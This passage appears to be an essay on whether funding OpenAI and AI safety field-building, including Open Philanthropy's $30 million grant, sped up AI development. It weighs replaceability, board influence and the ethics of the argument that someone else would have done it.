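At 0.001%, the trade is excellent on either reading of the 5%. At 0.1%, the two readings give opposite answers, and at a month or more the trade looks bad on both. Every loss would be ten times as large if 3,000 people were working on safety when advanced AI arrived. Researchers inside a leading lab may achieve more than those outside it, but each of the 15 extra researcher-years would have to be worth about 17 elsewhere to make up for a month lost by 3,000 people. So even if the first participant is right about the invented trade, they could be wrong about the grant.

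Greenblatt thought the grant's effect on the speed of AI development was tiny compared with the effect of OpenAI staff who shared effective altruists' concerns. He guessed that these staff had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and he did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far for alignment research over four years, and one commenter said the grant had apparently paid off. Another pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew that fast, 20% of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027.

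On 18 November, the day after the board dismissed Sam Altman, a commenter still thought the grant was a good bet but worried that Altman would return and remove the directors most concerned with safety. Altman returned within days, and two of those directors left the board.

### Do the labs count against building the safety field?

The argument returned in March 2026, this time about recruiting and training people to work on AI risk. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who makes grants in this area at Coefficient Giving, urged more people to do this work. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the sample was not representative and that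 respondents may have had the funder in mind because it ran the survey.

A commenter replied that such work, loosely construed, had also led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if their founding counted, the work had probably done far more harm than good. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He thought anyone who counts the costs that broadly should count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously. He wrote that those benefits might even outweigh the acceleration, although three years earlier he and Pace had published the complaint about the labs.

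Habryka is right that the movement's harms and benefits should be measured against the same baseline. Without the movement, there might have been fewer labs, but also fewer safety researchers and less public discussion of the risks. But his reply is about whether the movement did good overall, which can't show that it was right to fund labs, because donors could have paid for safety research and training without giving OpenAI or Anthropic anything.

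Another reply defended training programmes with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on safety, and a programme sends 500 more to each group. Capabilities researchers then outnumber safety researchers by seven to one instead of ten to one. The record of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looks much better than that even split. An analysis of its former participants found 49% working or interning in safety, 29% doing independent research on alignment and 1.4% working on capabilities. That is 35 safety jobs for each capabilities job, though another commenter put the ratio at eight to one.

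Both ratios favour the programme, but the original complaint was about a few people who started labs, and a headcount may not reflect their effect. If one of the 500 capabilities recruits founds a lab that draws another 5,000 people into capabilities work, the ratio rises to more than ten to one, slightly worse than before the programme began. A single new recruit probably poses less risk in 2026 than in 2010 or 2015, because so many people and so much money are already in AI. One participant gave that as a reason to keep recruiting even if the early labs were a mistake.

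### Claiming the influence but not the acceleration

Open Philanthropy's money could have bought influence over OpenAI even if it was too replaceable to speed the lab up, though critics can fairly ask how. Suppose OpenAI would have given a board seat to anyone who donated $30 million, and that without Open Philanthropy, another donor would have given the money three months later and appointed a director with no interest in safety. The grant then saved OpenAI at most three months, but Open Philanthropy's choice of director could matter for years. This is close to Dustin Moskovitz's view of the grant. The influence is the difference between what Karnofsky did and what the other director would have done, so evidence that Karnofsky attended meetings and argued for safety is not enough to establish it.

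Both claims can also be true if money was scarce only briefly. OpenAI was short of cash in late 2017, when a funder could ask for something in return, but it had Microsoft's billion dollars by 2019. A funder could have gained influence during the shortage and kept it after the money stopped affecting how fast OpenAI moved, much as Karnofsky kept his board seat until 2021.

The claims conflict if OpenAI had plenty of equally good offers with no conditions, because it would have had no financial reason to concede anything. They also conflict if someone credits the grant with the good that OpenAI did simply by existing, such as setting the precedents Karnofsky mentioned, because any help the grant gave OpenAI to survive that long also helped it survive to release ChatGPT.

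Even if other donors would have replaced the grant, it had an opportunity cost. In a later thread, a critic pointed out that $30 million could have run an organisation the size of Yudkowsky's research institute for about ten years at its 2017 budget. If other donors would have given OpenAI the full sum, Open Philanthropy's money only saved them $30 million, and the influence it gained was the only benefit to weigh against what safety research lost. The more replaceable the money was, the more the case for the grant depends on Karnofsky having achieved something on the board.

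The same critic argued that the grant had given OpenAI a significant amount of capital but had little effect on how the lab was run, since the board failed to remove Altman for good. But if OpenAI needed the money that badly, Open Philanthropy had bargaining power, and the complaint should be that it used that power poorly. Another commenter thought the real mistake was failing to keep the board seat after Karnofsky left. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that prediction markets had given Altman a substantial chance of staying out after the board dismissed him. So it was not obvious even in November 2023 that the board would fail, let alone when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

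### Is being replaceable an excuse?

Even if the replacement argument is correct, a funder who believes a lab is dangerous may be wrong to pay for it. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In his example, George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist tells him that if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

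Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, seem bound to tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons research will probably go more slowly. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, because he would be spending his working life on something he believed was wrong. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains the utilitarian reply, which is that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having. Utilitarians say a commitment to refusing is hard to defend if it makes his children poorer and the weapons deadlier.

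Tallinn's reason for investing in labs resembles the older chemist's argument, since he hoped to be a worried shareholder in place of an indifferent one. But George is competing for a single post, whereas a lab can often accept an extra investor's money and grow. The comparison works best for a board seat or a funding round with more buyers than shares, and badly for DeepMind in 2010, when another investor might not have replaced one who refused. Even George could add a researcher to the field by taking the job, if the zealous rival then finds work at another weapons laboratory.

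The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He notes that most people are reluctant to take it seriously in cases like George's, but that anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to dispute. He distinguishes it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

Glover answers that claim with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. If each bandit steals one bowl of 100 beans, each plainly harms somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but they all go hungry. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total. A funder therefore can't excuse a payment because it was only 0.05% of the money going into AI. But the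 story doesn't answer the replacement argument, because if another bandit would have taken the absent one's share, the villagers would have lost just as many beans.

Butterflies and Wheels' short essay *If I don't do it somebody else will* rejects that excuse entirely, because an act with bad consequences is wrong even if someone else might have done it. Most consequentialists would disagree, because they compare an act with what would have happened otherwise. The essay is more persuasive in pointing out that people usually make this excuse when they have something to gain. That is a reason to be more suspicious of it when it comes from Anthropic's shareholders than from Open Philanthropy, which could not profit from its grant.

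For a consequentialist, replaceability excuses an investor only for the harm that would have happened anyway. If there was an 80% chance that another investor would have funded the lab, a fifth of the expected harm remains, which may still be too much if the harm is very large. The investor's choice can also influence others, since a public refusal can make it easier for them to refuse and a public investment can reassure them.

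Glover worried that if everyone felt free to use the excuse, people would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it made no difference. According to Pomona College, one remedy he considered was to keep the idea among a few people who could use it properly. Donors who defend their grants on public forums can hardly do that, because other investors can read the argument and use it themselves.
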